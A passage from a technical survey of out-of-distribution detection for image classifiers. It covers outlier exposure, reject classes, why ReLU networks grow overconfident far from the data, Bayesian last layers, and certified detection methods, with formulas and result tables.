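The penalty applies to a known image only if its feature vector is shorter than ξ, but to a negative example if the vector has any length above zero. If the last layer has no bias terms, a feature vector of zero makes every logit zero, so every class gets the same probability. The entropic loss alone can also reach its minimum with a long feature vector, if that vector is perpendicular to the weights of every class. A small change to such a vector could make the classifier confident again. Adding the penalty makes zero the only minimum. After training, the average feature vector length was 77 for digits and 2.2 for unfamiliar images.

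For the comparison, they set the threshold so that each network accepted only 1% of the unfamiliar images, then measured the share of known images that it both accepted and classified correctly. The digit networks used handwritten letters as negative examples, and the CIFAR-10 networks used half of the broad categories in CIFAR-100. The other half served as a test set. The "scaled" score is the softmax probability multiplied by the length of the feature vector.

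| Known images | Unfamiliar images | Ordinary softmax | Reject class | Entropic open-set | Objectosphere | Scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Devanagari characters | 7.8% | 75.3% | 95.8% | 96.6% | – |
| Digits | Letters in computer fonts (NotMNIST) | 49.5% | 90.7% | 95.2% | 95.6% | – |
| Digits | CIFAR-10 | 92.9% | 97.3% | 98.0% | 97.9% | – |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 46.0% | 48.0% | 42.8% | 50.7% | 54.5% |
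| CIFAR-10 | Rest of CIFAR-100 | 23.4% | 34.3% | 35.0% | 36.0% | 43.3% |

The even spread clearly beat the reject class on characters. On photographs the advantage was small, and on house numbers the entropic loss did worse than a network trained without negative examples. The scaled score did best on both sets of photographs, so the length of the features carried information that softmax lost. The losses may also be useful outside image classification. *Raman spectroscopy in open world learning settings using the Objectosphere approach* (2021) applies both losses to a classifier that recognises amino acids from light spectra, and reports 89% fewer inconclusive results with the objectosphere loss than with the entropic one.

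The choice of negative examples again made a large difference. A digit network trained with letters as negatives could reject CIFAR pictures, but one trained with CIFAR pictures as negatives could not reject letters. Dhamija and colleagues attribute this to the similarity between letters and digits. Because the two have similar strokes, separating them requires finer features than separating digits from photographs.

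### Outlier exposure

If nobody knows which negative examples will be useful, one can try a very large and varied set. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, did this with 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of small photographs from the web, after removing the pictures that also appear in CIFAR. For classifiers of larger pictures, they used the roughly 22,000 classes of the full ImageNet collection, without the usual thousand. Their loss on image classifiers is:

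L = E_in[−log p_y(x)] + λ · E_out[−(1/K) · Σ_k log p_k(x)]

The outlier exposure loss was not new, since it has the same gradient as the confidence loss when λ = β. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) notes concurrent work on a similar idea for small-scale image classification, and credits outlier exposure with extending the idea to large images, text and density models.

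Hendrycks and colleagues trained existing classifiers with this loss for ten more passes over the known data. They chose λ = 0.5 using uniform noise and altered copies of known pictures rather than the test sets. The next table gives the AUROC for plain confidence before and after outlier exposure. Tiny ImageNet has 200 classes.

| Test images | CIFAR-10 classifier | CIFAR-100 classifier | Tiny ImageNet classifier |
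|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 94.7% → 99.6% | 64.7% → 95.7% | 33.7% → 76.5% |
| Noise with only two pixel values | 79.9% → 99.8% | 79.4% → 93.0% | 62.0% → 65.1% |
| Generated blobs | 94.5% → 99.8% | 75.3% → 97.2% | 48.2% → 100% |
| Textures | 88.4% → 97.7% | 73.8% → 84.8% | 70.4% → 98.5% |
| House numbers | 91.8% → 98.4% | 71.4% → 86.9% | 80.8% → 99.8% |
| Scenes (Places365) | 87.8% → 96.2% | 74.2% → 86.5% | 76.9% → 99.8% |
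| The other CIFAR dataset | 87.9% → 93.3% | 75.4% → 75.7% | – |

Training on auxiliary sets of natural photographs greatly improved even the rejection of noise, and it helped a house-number classifier reject photographed letters and emojis. This transfer was better than Dhamija and colleagues saw from CIFAR pictures to handwritten letters, perhaps because the web photographs were far more varied. But the CIFAR-100 classifier became hardly any better at rejecting CIFAR-10 pictures, which show new objects of a similar kind.

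The Tiny ImageNet results are the reverse of what one might expect. After outlier exposure, that classifier separated scenes and house numbers from its known classes almost perfectly, but it still handled noise badly. Part of the fault lay in the score. Confidence depends on the largest probability alone, while the loss pushes all of them towards 1/K. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore also tried the outlier term of the loss as a score:

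s(x) = −(1/K) · Σ_k log p_k(x)

Suppose a ten-class network assigns two images a confidence of 0.4 each. For the first image, the other nine classes share the remaining 0.6 equally, and the score is 2.53. For the second, another class also gets 0.4 and the other eight share 0.2 equally, so the score is 3.13, further from the minimum of 2.30. On the Tiny ImageNet classifier, using this score instead of the confidence raised the AUROC for Gaussian noise from 76.5% to 97.1%. The network had learned to respond differently to noise, but most of the difference did not show up in the confidence.

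Outlier exposure cost very little accuracy. The error rate on CIFAR-10 rose from 5.16% to 5.27% when Hendrycks and colleagues added the photographs at the end, and fell to 4.26% when they used them from the start. Detection also improved more in the second case. With a threshold that rejected 95% of unfamiliar images, an ordinary classifier also rejected 34.9% of the known ones. That share fell to 9.5% with late exposure and 6.2% with exposure throughout. (They call this measure FPR95, but it counts errors on the known images, the reverse of the usual definition.)

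The same idea partly fixed a density model's failure to detect unfamiliar images. Hendrycks and colleagues trained PixelCNN++ on CIFAR-10, then added a penalty whenever a web photograph's negative log density wasn't at least one unit per pixel higher than a CIFAR-10 image's. The AUROC for detecting house numbers rose from 15.8% to 75.8%, but for noise with two pixel values it rose only from 44.2% to 56.5%.

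### Artificial outliers compared with real ones

Hendrycks and colleagues also tried to make outliers without collecting photographs, by adding noise to pictures of the known classes. The classifier "quickly memorized this statistical pattern" and became no better at detecting new kinds of unfamiliar image. The noisy pictures still showed objects from the known classes, so only the noise set them apart, and a network could achieve a low loss on them by detecting noise alone.

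Generated images did slightly better. Hendrycks and colleagues ran Lee and colleagues' published code with its default settings, so that they could test one network on all the test sets without tuning. They then continued training the same network on real photographs. The figures are average AUROC.

| Known classes | Ordinary training | With generated images | With real photographs added |
|---|---|---|---|
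| CIFAR-10 | 88.1% | 89.6% | 97.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 67.2% | 69.3% | 77.9% |

This suggests that much of the gain in the 2017 experiments depended on tuning to each test set. It doesn't show that generated outliers are always worse. The generators of the time could not reliably produce images as large as those in Tiny ImageNet, so Hendrycks and colleagues left that dataset out of the comparison. A generator that works only from the known classes also has no information about other objects, whereas a web collection contains thousands of them.

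### The best possible output under each loss

Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022) showed in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* that the reject class and outlier exposure, though they look different, estimate much the same quantities. They did this by working out what an ideal network would output if it minimised each loss exactly.

Let p_in(x) be the density of the known training images at x, and p_out(x) the density of the negative ones. If training uses equal numbers of both, the probability that an image x came from the known set is:

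w(x) = p_in(x) / (p_in(x) + p_out(x))

Let c_k(x) be the true probability of class k for a known image that looks like x. For a network with a reject class and outputs q_1, …, q_{K+1}, the expected loss at x is:

−w · Σ_k c_k · log q_k − (1 − w) · log q_{K+1}

The numbers multiplying the logarithms are all at least zero and add up to one. A loss of this form is smallest when each output equals the number that multiplies its logarithm, because the derivative with respect to each logit is the difference between the two. The best outputs are therefore:

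q_k = w · c_k for each known class

q_{K+1} = 1 − w = p_out / (p_in + p_out)

Under outlier exposure with λ = 1, there is no reject class, and a negative example contributes equally to all K known classes:

−w · Σ_k c_k · log q_k − (1 − w) · (1/K) · Σ_k log q_k

Collecting the terms for each class gives:

q_k = w · c_k + (1 − w) / K

So the reject class takes the share 1 − w for itself, and outlier exposure divides that same share equally among the known classes.

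Suppose there are ten classes and the two densities are equal at x, so that w = 0.5. Suppose also that a known image like x would certainly belong to class 3. With a reject class, the ideal network gives 0.5 to class 3 and 0.5 to the reject class. Given the same evidence, the ideal network with outlier exposure gives 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55 to class 3 and 0.05 to each of the other nine classes.

Weighting the loss on the negative examples by λ changes w to p_in / (p_in + λ · p_out). Hendrycks and colleagues used λ = 0.5, which in this example gives a w of 2/3 and a confidence of 0.70 under outlier exposure.

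### Where the loss doesn't fix the answer

If neither training set has any density at x, then w is zero divided by zero, and even minimizing the loss perfectly does not determine the output at x. The output there depends on how the network extrapolates from other images. A collection of web photographs contains practically no static, so minimizing the loss does not require a network with outlier exposure to be unsure about static. In the experiments above, the CIFAR-10 classifier extrapolated well to noise, and the Tiny ImageNet classifier much less well.

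One possible way to close the gap is to use uniform noise as the negative set, because it has some density everywhere. If pixel values lie between 0 and 1, that density is 1, and w = p_in / (p_in + 1). Since w rises with p_in, an ideal network trained to separate photographs from uniform noise would rank images in the same order as an ideal density model.

Real networks fall far short of that ideal. Bitterwolf and colleagues trained one to separate CIFAR-10 from uniform noise and got an AUROC of 100% on that noise. On seven other kinds of image, the average was 45.9%, slightly worse than guessing. One of the seven was smooth noise, made by blurring uniform noise and stretching its contrast back to the full range, and the AUROC on it was 47.1%. A filter that compares neighbouring pixels would fail in the same way. Randomly drawn pixels practically never look like a photograph, so training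 gives the network no examples near the boundary it would need to learn.

The same reasoning applies to the likelihood ratios of Ren and colleagues, which compare a density model of clean pictures with one of corrupted pictures. An ideal ratio ranks pictures in the same order as a network trained to separate the two sets. Bitterwolf and colleagues ran the published code but could not reproduce the main result on CIFAR-10. They got an AUROC of 12.6% on house numbers, while Ren and colleagues had reported 93%.

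### Coins and poker chips

Although the losses share w, the usual scores combine it with the class probabilities in different ways. Let m be the largest of the class probabilities c_k. A detector can use one minus the reject probability, the largest known-class probability of a network with a reject class, or the confidence under outlier exposure. For ideal networks, these are:

s_1 = w

s_2 = w · m

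s_3 = w · m + (1 − w) / K

Bitterwolf and colleagues illustrate the difference with a classifier that names the country that issued a one-euro coin. One side of the coin has a national design, while the other is the same everywhere. The negative examples are poker chips. With ten countries, the scores are:

| Photograph | w | m | s_1 | s_2 | s_3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National side of a coin | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
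| Common side of a coin | 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Poker chip | 0 | any | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |

Outlier exposure gives the common side and the poker chip the same output, an even spread over the countries, so no threshold can separate the known object from the unknown one. A network with a reject class can separate them with either of its scores, which is a reason to use a reject class wherever known images are often ambiguous. The defect matters less if the system should decline to name a country for the common side anyway, but its output still doesn't show why it declined.

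The class probabilities may also be worth using, because the estimate of w reflects the negative examples in training and may be wrong for new kinds of unfamiliar image. If the classifier is unsure which class such an image belongs to, s_2 and s_3 will be lower than s_1, so a detector that uses either of them may still reject the image.

Bitterwolf and colleagues compared the methods using the same network, training schedule and negative examples. The negative examples came from OpenImages, a collection of about nine million photographs. The figures below are FPR95 with CIFAR-10 as the known data.

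| Method | Uniform noise | Smooth noise | House numbers | CIFAR-100 | Average of seven sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 17.5% | 65.8% | 47.9% | 60.4% | 53.0% |
| Outlier exposure | 0.0% | 0.0% | 9.6% | 54.1% | 15.2% |
| Reject class, score s_1 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.4% | 72.0% | 18.8% |
| Reject class, score s_2 | 0.1% | 2.1% | 7.5% | 55.2% | 16.5% |

With all three ways of using the photographs, the network accepted almost no noise, including the smooth noise that the network trained on uniform noise had failed to reject. On CIFAR-100, whose objects resemble the known classes, none of them did much better than the ordinary classifier. The reject probability alone did considerably worse there, although it was the best score on house numbers, which look nothing like the known classes.

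In the identically trained networks, the reject class did about as well as outlier exposure, although Hendrycks and colleagues had found it less competitive. Averaged over five combinations of known and negative data, FPR95 was 19.5% for outlier exposure and between 19.3% and 19.6% for the reject class, depending on the score. Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend s_2 as the safest choice when the future inputs are unknown, because it can handle the coins and also uses the classifier's uncertainty.

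They got a slightly lower average, 18.4%, from a network that had a separate yes-or-no output for "known image" alongside an ordinary softmax over the classes, with all the earlier layers shared. Training two separate networks for the same tasks worked less well. With CIFAR-100 as the known data, FPR95 averaged 41.9% for separate networks and 33.1% for the shared one, which suggests that learning to recognise outliers also improves the features the classifier uses.

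### Which photographs to use

Since the losses differ so little, the choice of negative images matters more. Their variety is more important than their number. Hendrycks and colleagues typically used about 1% of the 80 million web photographs, but 50,000 photographs worked nearly as well. They also trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with outliers from different numbers of CIFAR-100 classes and measured the area under the precision–recall curve, which takes account of how rare unfamiliar images are. The area was 78.5% with ten outlier classes, 85.1% with thirty and 85.3% with fifty.

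Bitterwolf and colleagues used pictures of house numbers, a large set that lacks variety, as the reject class for a CIFAR-10 classifier. With the score s_1 and the usual threshold, the network rejected every house number in the test set but accepted 100% of uniform noise and 55% of CIFAR-100 pictures. With outlier exposure, the network accepted 92% of the uniform noise. This agrees with the failure Lee and colleagues saw with the same two datasets in 2017.

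Even when the outliers are varied, the network can learn to spot them by an irrelevant feature. Bitterwolf and colleagues found that training failed when they shrank the outliers with a different resizing method from the one used for the known pictures. The network separated the training sets perfectly by recognising the traces of resizing, and learned nothing that carried over to other datasets. Hendrycks and colleagues had the same problem with text, and detection improved considerably when they made the outliers' format more like that of the known data.

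The source of the outlier photographs can also make a classifier look better at rejecting unfamiliar images than it is. Both CIFAR datasets come from 80 Million Tiny Images, so when a CIFAR-10 classifier trains on other pictures from that collection, CIFAR-100 pictures are less unfamiliar to it than they seem. In Bitterwolf and colleagues' tests, outlier exposure accepted 26.1% of CIFAR-100 pictures when the outliers came from Tiny Images and 54.1% when they came from OpenImages. The training also differed in other ways, so the shared source may not explain the whole gap, but they regard it as the reason Tiny Images works better. Its creators have since withdrawn the collection because it contained offensive images, and Bitterwolf and colleagues considered finding an equally good replacement an open problem.

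In some applications, the negative images have their own labels. Bitterwolf and colleagues describe a system by Roy and colleagues (2021) for detecting skin diseases absent from a classifier's training data. Its training outliers are other diseases, each with a separate output. The detector adds up the probabilities of these outputs, which worked much better than putting the diseases in a single reject class. This result fits Dhamija and colleagues' objection that a single class forces dissimilar things together. However, the method requires experts to label the different diseases in images that the system will only reject.

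Choosing the outliers closest to the known classes involves a tradeoff. When Hendrycks and colleagues gave more weight to outliers that were difficult for the network, it became better at rejecting the hardest unfamiliar images but slightly worse at rejecting noise.

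## 2019 onwards: what can be proved about confidence on noise

Training with outliers doesn't determine what a network outputs for inputs that neither set of training images covers. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that, for the most common kind of network, confidence almost always approaches 100% as an input moves ever further from the training data. Later researchers changed the network to prevent this, or proved that confidence stays low in small regions around particular unfamiliar images.

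### Why confidence approaches one

A rectified linear unit, or ReLU, outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Most convolutional networks consist of ReLUs, weighted sums and pooling. If an input changes without switching any of these units on or off, the whole network behaves like a single linear function plus a constant. Only finitely many on–off combinations exist, so the space of inputs divides into finitely many regions. Within each region, the logits are:

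f(x) = Vx + a

V is a matrix with one row v_k for each class, and a is a list of K constants. Both differ from region to region.

The theorem concerns an input αx, where x is fixed and α grows, so that the input moves away from zero in a straight line. The proof has three steps:

1. Each region is convex, so a straight line that leaves a region cannot come back to it. Since there are finitely many regions, the line eventually enters one that it never leaves.
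2. In that last region, the logit of class k exceeds that of class l by α(v_k − v_l)·x + (a_k − a_l). The first term grows in proportion to α, and the second stays fixed.
3. If v_k·x is largest for class k, its lead over every other class grows without limit. Its probability, 1 / (1 + Σ exp(f_l − f_k)) with the sum over the other classes, therefore approaches 1.

The theorem assumes that no two rows of V are identical, which Hein and colleagues consider a very weak condition. Two classes can still tie for the largest v_k·x, but only in a negligible set of directions.

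Suppose there are two classes, and the lead of one logit over the other starts at zero and grows by 0.1 per unit of distance. After 10 units, the lead is 1 and the confidence is 0.73. After 100 units, the lead is 10 and the confidence is 0.99995. If the logits are divided by a temperature of 1,000, as ODIN can do, the confidence still reaches 0.99995, but after 100,000 units.

The theorem does not determine which class scores highest, so a network with a reject class could score that class highest in every direction far from the data. Ordinary training does not ensure this, but a designer can build it into the network.

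### Pixel values have limits

The main objection, which Hein and colleagues raise themselves, is that nobody can move an image arbitrarily far. If pixel values must lie between 0 and 1, no CIFAR-size image is more than about 55 units from a black one. In the two-class example, this limits the lead to 5.5 and the confidence to 0.996. Uniform static can be scaled up even less, because at least one of its 3,072 values is almost always very close to 1. Even a 1% increase in every value usually takes it out of the allowed range.

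Hein and colleagues measured how far they had to scale uniform static before ordinary networks reached 99.9% confidence. The median factor was 1.5 for a digit network, 28.1 for house numbers, 8.1 for CIFAR-10 and 9.9 for CIFAR-100. They then cut off the values that exceeded the allowed maximum, and at least 98.7% of the resulting images still received over 95% confidence. These images were valid but no longer ordinary static. At a factor of 8.1, about 88% of the values end up at the maximum, which leaves a mostly white picture with scattered specks. The theorem does not cover this result, because cutting off the large values moves the input off the straight line along which it was scaled.

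The theorem also does not explain how confident a network is about ordinary noise. On blurred noise within the allowed range, the average confidence was 46% for the digit network, 72% for house numbers, 83% for CIFAR-10 and 61% for CIFAR-100, although the theorem applies equally to all four. After training on such noise with equal probability for every class as the target, all four networks had the lowest possible average confidence on it, even though the theorem still applies to them. When Hein and colleagues also optimised the training noise to raise the network's confidence, the median scaling factor for digits rose to 3 × 10^15. The theorem therefore rules out a network with low confidence on every possible input, but not one with low confidence on every noise image that a camera could produce or a file could store.

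In *Simplification Is All You Need Against Out-of-Distribution Overconfidence*, Tang, Hou and colleagues (2025) offer a different explanation for overconfidence on unfamiliar images, which is that networks have too much capacity and nonlinearity. They reduce capacity through distillation, which trains a smaller network to imitate a larger one, and reduce nonlinearity by removing some of the ReLUs. They report that each change lowers overconfidence, and that combining them beats earlier methods and also helps existing detectors.

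This seems to contradict Goodfellow and colleagues, who thought networks were too linear. But in their tests, a classifier without hidden layers was confident about static less often than deep networks. The theorem also applies to a purely linear classifier, which has a single region that extends to infinity. Simplifying a network can therefore reduce its confidence at the distances where real inputs lie, but cannot prevent that confidence from approaching 1 much further out.

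### Mixing in an even spread

Some networks do become unsure far from the data. Hein and colleagues proved this for radial basis function networks, whose logits all fade to zero with distance, but Goodfellow and colleagues had already conceded that such networks generalise poorly. Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, therefore kept an ordinary ReLU classifier and combined it with a separate part that fades with distance. Their method, Certified Certain Uncertainty (CCU), gives class k the probability:

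p_k(x) = (c_k(x) · p_in(x) + (λ/K) · p_out(x)) / (p_in(x) + λ · p_out(x))

Here c_k is the ReLU classifier's own softmax probability, p_in and p_out are estimated densities of known and unfamiliar images, and λ is the assumed ratio of unfamiliar to known images, set to 1 in the paper. The formula is the same as the one for the best possible output under outlier exposure, w · c_k + (1 − w)/K. In outlier exposure, the network learns that output from examples, whereas CCU calculates w from two explicit density models, so w has a definite value even where there are no training images.

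Meinke and Hein use two density models, each a mixture of 100 Gaussians. They fit p_in to the known images and p_out to web photographs from 80 Million Tiny Images. During training, they keep every Gaussian in p_out at least twice as wide as the widest in p_in. The density of a narrow Gaussian falls faster with distance than that of a wide one, so the ratio p_in/p_out falls to zero in every direction.

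In one dimension, suppose that each mixture is a single Gaussian centred at zero, with standard deviations of 1 and 2, and that the ReLU classifier is always certain of its label. With ten classes, the combined confidence is 0.70 at the centre, 0.16 at a distance of 3 and 0.1002 at a distance of 5. However large the logits become, they affect only the part of the confidence weighted by w, and w is almost zero at a distance of 5.

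CCU also gives a bound for a whole ball around an image. No point in a ball of radius R is more than R closer to a Gaussian's centre, or R further from it, than the middle of the ball is. This gives a largest possible value b for p_in/p_out, and therefore:

confidence ≤ (1/K) · (1 + K·b/λ) / (1 + b/λ)

With ten classes, λ = 1 and b = 0.01, the confidence cannot exceed 0.109 anywhere in the ball.

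Meinke and Hein drew 200 uniform noise images for each dataset and found the largest ball around each image in which confidence provably stayed within 1.1 times the lowest possible value, a bound of 11% for ten classes. The balls were large, but none contained a training or test picture. Even if confidence reached the bound in every ball, the AUROC would be 99.9% for house numbers, 94.7% for CIFAR-10 and 98.7% for CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-10 figure is lower because confidence was below 11% on 5.3% of the real test pictures. For digits and clothing, confidence was above the bound on every real picture, so the guaranteed AUROC is 100%.

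For every noise image on all five datasets, a search inside the same balls found a nearby image to which the outlier exposure network gave more confidence than to the median real picture. CCU was almost as accurate as an ordinary network on most datasets. Its error rate was 5.8% on CIFAR-10 and 25.9% on CIFAR-100, compared with 5.6% and 23.3% for the ordinary network. It detected unaltered unfamiliar images about as well as outlier exposure did.

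The guarantee is much weaker near real photographs, because a hundred Gaussians cannot model the difference between a dog and a chimpanzee. It also depends on the distance measure. CCU scales each direction by how much the known pictures vary in it, so a faint change that rarely occurs in photographs can count as a large distance. This probably explains why its guaranteed AUROC was zero, even for uniform noise, in a later test that allowed small independent changes to every pixel.

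### A Bayesian last layer

Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, found a remedy that needs no density model and no retraining. An ordinary network has one fixed value for each weight. They replace the last layer's weights with a Gaussian distribution, centred on the trained weights μ, whose covariance Σ describes how uncertain the weights are. They average the prediction over this distribution. With two classes and features φ, the confidence is approximately the logistic function σ(|z|) = 1/(1 + exp(−|z|)), where:

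z = μᵀφ / √(1 + (π/8) · φᵀΣφ)

If the features become ten times as large, so does the numerator. Once the features are large, the denominator grows by the same factor, so the ratio levels off.

In the earlier two-class example, suppose distance is the only feature and its trained weight is 0.1. If the weight's standard deviation is also 0.1, confidence after 100 units is 0.83 instead of 0.99995, and it never rises much further. If the standard deviation is 0.02, the limit is 0.9997. The theorem proves that the limit is below one, but how far below depends on how uncertain the weights are.

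Kristiadi and colleagues estimate uncertainty in the weights with a Laplace approximation, which uses the curvature of the training loss around the trained weights. Where the loss curves sharply, the data determine a weight precisely. They choose the remaining free setting, the variance assumed for the weights before training, so that confidence is high on known images and low on uniform noise. Noise therefore still serves as a negative example, but only for setting that one number.

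With two classes, this method never changes the chosen label, so accuracy stays the same. The theorem covers only the two-class case. For more than two classes, Kristiadi and colleagues tested uniform noise multiplied by 2,000, which is far outside the range of valid images. The table compares an ordinary network with the same network after the Bayesian treatment of its last layer.

| Known images | Average confidence on scaled noise | AUROC |
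|---|---|---|
| Digits | 100.0% → 99.9% | 0.1% → 9.6% |
| House numbers | 98.7% → 27.5% | 11.9% → 99.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 98.7% → 17.4% | 10.9% → 100.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 99.5% → 5.9% | 2.8% → 99.9% |

The paper concludes that the Bayesian methods perform well far from the data, but the digit network is an exception. Applying one of the more computationally demanding approximations to all its layers raised its AUROC to 97.3%. The change was small for unfamiliar photographs, where the AUROC on house numbers rose from 95.8% to 96.4% with CIFAR-10 as the known data. The method fixes the problem that the ReLU theorem describes, but most unfamiliar images pose a different one.

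### Bounding the effect of every small change

If an attack fails to raise the confidence on an image, a better attack may still succeed. A certificate rules this out by giving an upper limit on the confidence for every input in a stated region. Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, trained networks to have such limits around unfamiliar images as well as noise. Their method, Guaranteed Out-Of-distribution Detection (GOOD), covers every image reachable by changing each pixel value by at most ε.

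The limits come from interval bound propagation. The method starts with an interval from x − ε to x + ε for each pixel value x, then calculates the interval of possible outputs for each unit, layer by layer. The upper limit of a weighted sum uses the top of each interval with a positive weight and the bottom of each interval with a negative weight. If x_1 lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and x_2 between 0.1 and 0.3, then 2x_1 − x_2 lies between 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 and 1.2 − 0.1 = 1.1.

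At the last layer, this gives an upper limit D_kl for the amount by which the logit of class k can exceed that of class l. The confidence anywhere in the region is then at most:

max over k of 1 / Σ_l exp(−D_kl)

With ten classes, if no logit can exceed another by more than 1, the confidence cannot exceed 0.23.

These limits always hold, but they are often loose. If two units pass on the same pixel value, which lies between 0.4 and 0.6, their difference is always zero. The interval calculation allows anything from −0.2 to 0.2 because it treats the two values as independent. Such errors accumulate over layers, so the calculation gives no useful limit for an ordinary deep network.

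GOOD therefore makes the limits part of the training. For each outlier, it replaces the outlier exposure loss with:

L = log(D²/2 + 1)

where D is the largest of the D_kl. The logarithm keeps the huge limits of early training from overwhelming the loss on known images, and Bitterwolf and colleagues also increase ε gradually. The outliers were 50 million web photographs from Tiny Images.

Some of those photographs show CIFAR-10 objects such as dogs, and forcing low confidence in a region around them also lowers confidence on the dogs in CIFAR-10. One version of GOOD therefore applies the strict loss only to the 80% of outliers in each batch with the lowest upper limits on confidence, and uses ε = 0 for the rest. The next table gives the guaranteed AUROC, which compares the ordinary confidence on each known picture with the upper limit for each unfamiliar one.

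| Known images | Largest change ε | Accuracy | Uniform noise | Other unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0.3 | 98.7% | 100.0% | CIFAR-10 in grey 99.4%, clothing 78.0%, letters 3.3% |
| House numbers | 0.03 | 96.3% | 99.8% | Classrooms 98.9%, CIFAR-10 98.1%, CIFAR-100 97.3% |
| CIFAR-10, strict loss on all outliers | 0.01 | 90.1% | 99.0% | Classrooms 61.0%, house numbers 56.9%, CIFAR-100 54.2% |
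| CIFAR-10, strict loss on 80% | 0.01 | 90.1% | 95.3% | Classrooms 55.2%, CIFAR-100 42.3%, house numbers 38.0% |

Noise was again the easy case. With CIFAR-10 as the known data, the guarantees for photographs are near or below the 50% expected from guessing, even though a change of 0.01 is hardly visible. They still prove that GOOD has a better worst case than outlier exposure on CIFAR-100. An attack with the same ε reduced outlier exposure's AUROC there to 11.0%, so its worst case is no better than that, while GOOD's is at least 42.3% or 54.2%. The guarantees don't show the same advantage on the letters, where outlier exposure kept an AUROC of 50.9% under attack and GOOD guarantees only 3.3%.

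Without an attack, however, the digit network separated letters from digits with an AUROC of 99.0%, though it had not trained on letters. Its average confidence on letters was 27.1%, compared with 87.9% under outlier exposure. On CIFAR-10, the strict loss was worse than outlier exposure at detecting unaltered CIFAR-100 pictures. The AUROC was 70.0% with the loss on all outliers and 85.6% with the loss on 80% of them, compared with 92.4% under outlier exposure.

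A certificate applies to one image and images very close to it. Two CIFAR-size images of uniform static typically lie about 22.6 units apart, while changing every value by 0.01 moves an image by only 0.55, so the certificate for one static image does not cover another. The guarantees in the table come from computing a separate limit on confidence for every test image. The method does not prove that a new kind of image will have a low limit, so transfer to unseen kinds of input remains an experimental result.

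### A separate detector with a certificate

GOOD appears to lose almost no accuracy, because an ordinary network of the same design also scored 90.1% on CIFAR-10. Certified classification lowers accuracy much more. An earlier interval-trained network that had to resist changes to known pictures scored only 71.2%, at a slightly smaller ε. But Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, point out that loose limits restrict GOOD to shallow networks, which are far less accurate than the best classifiers, and that it does not scale to ImageNet.

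Their method, ProoD, certifies only a separate yes-or-no network, the discriminator, which estimates the probability d(x) that an image is a known one. An ordinary deep classifier supplies the class probabilities c_k. The output is:

p_k(x) = c_k(x) · d(x) + (1 − d(x)) / K

This is the CCU formula again, with the discriminator in place of the two density models. No c_k can exceed 1, so if d stays below a limit d_max in some region, the confidence there is at most:

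((K − 1)/K) · d_max + 1/K

With ten classes, a d_max of 0.1 limits confidence to 0.19, even if an attacker fully controls the classifier's output. A d_max of 0.9 gives a limit of 0.91, which is nearly useless. Interval bounds only have to cover the discriminator's single output, not every pair of classes, which makes training more stable and allows many classes.

Meinke and colleagues first train the discriminator, using the upper limit of its output for outliers and its ordinary output for known pictures. They then freeze it and train the classifier with outlier exposure on the combined output of the two. The classifier is usually already unsure about an unaltered unfamiliar photograph, so a mediocre discriminator does little harm. If someone alters the photograph to make the classifier confident, the discriminator limits the effect.

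The two goals still conflict somewhat. Training gives known images and worst-case outliers equal weight, which tends to make d low even for known images. Meinke and colleagues correct this by adding a constant Δ to the discriminator's logit. For an outlier with a d_max of 0.1, a Δ of 2 raises d_max to 0.45 and the confidence limit from 0.19 to 0.51. They don't learn Δ during training, because training would keep raising Δ to increase confidence on known images until the guarantee disappeared. With a Δ chosen on the training outliers, they report almost no loss of accuracy or of ordinary outlier detection.

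ProoD also avoids overconfidence far from the data. All the weights in the discriminator's last layer are negative, and the ReLU features they multiply cannot be, so larger features can only lower the logit of "known". The discriminator is still a ReLU network, and its confidence still grows with distance, but the probability it assigns to "known" approaches zero. The combined output therefore approaches equal probabilities for all classes.

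### Certificates from added noise

Interval bounds require access to every layer, and the network has to train for them. Randomised smoothing treats the detector as a black box. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of an image, runs the detector on each copy and uses the share g that it accepts. A standard result limits how fast this share can change. If x′ is within a distance R of x, measured as ordinary straight-line distance, then:

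g(x′) ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(g(x)) + R/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the detector accepts 1% of the noisy copies of an image, it accepts at most 9% of the copies of any image one σ away. An attacker has to move the image at least 2.33σ before the share can reach half. In practice one estimates g from a sample, so the certificate holds with high probability rather than certainty, and each image requires many runs.

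More noise gives a wider guarantee but makes real pictures harder to recognise. Diffusion denoised smoothing deals with this by cleaning the noisy copies before classifying them. *Beyond Classification* (2025) describes the procedure for classifiers. It uses a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise from images in stages, where each stage t has a constant α_t that sets its noise level. The method adds noise with variance (1 − α_t)/α_t to the image and multiplies the result by √α_t so that it matches the diffusion model's input at that stage. The diffusion model then removes the noise, and the classifier labels the cleaned image. An α_t of 0.8 corresponds to noise with standard deviation σ = 0.5.

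Franco, Korth and colleagues (2023) applied smoothing to rejection in *Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection*. Their certificate covers a ball around the input and works with any architecture, without additional training. They report average improvements over earlier approaches of about 13% for CIFAR-10 and 5% for CIFAR-100 across all their detection measures. Meinke and colleagues reported that an earlier smoothing method did considerably worse than the best detectors even without an attack. Smoothing remains in use for robust detection, as in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (2026).

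The denoising step could make static harder to detect. A diffusion model trained on photographs removes whatever doesn't look like a photograph, so it may give static some of the smoothness of one. A detector that relied on differences between neighbouring pixels would then lose its best evidence. If it accepted most of the denoised copies, the certificate would still be valid, but it would certify the wrong answer.

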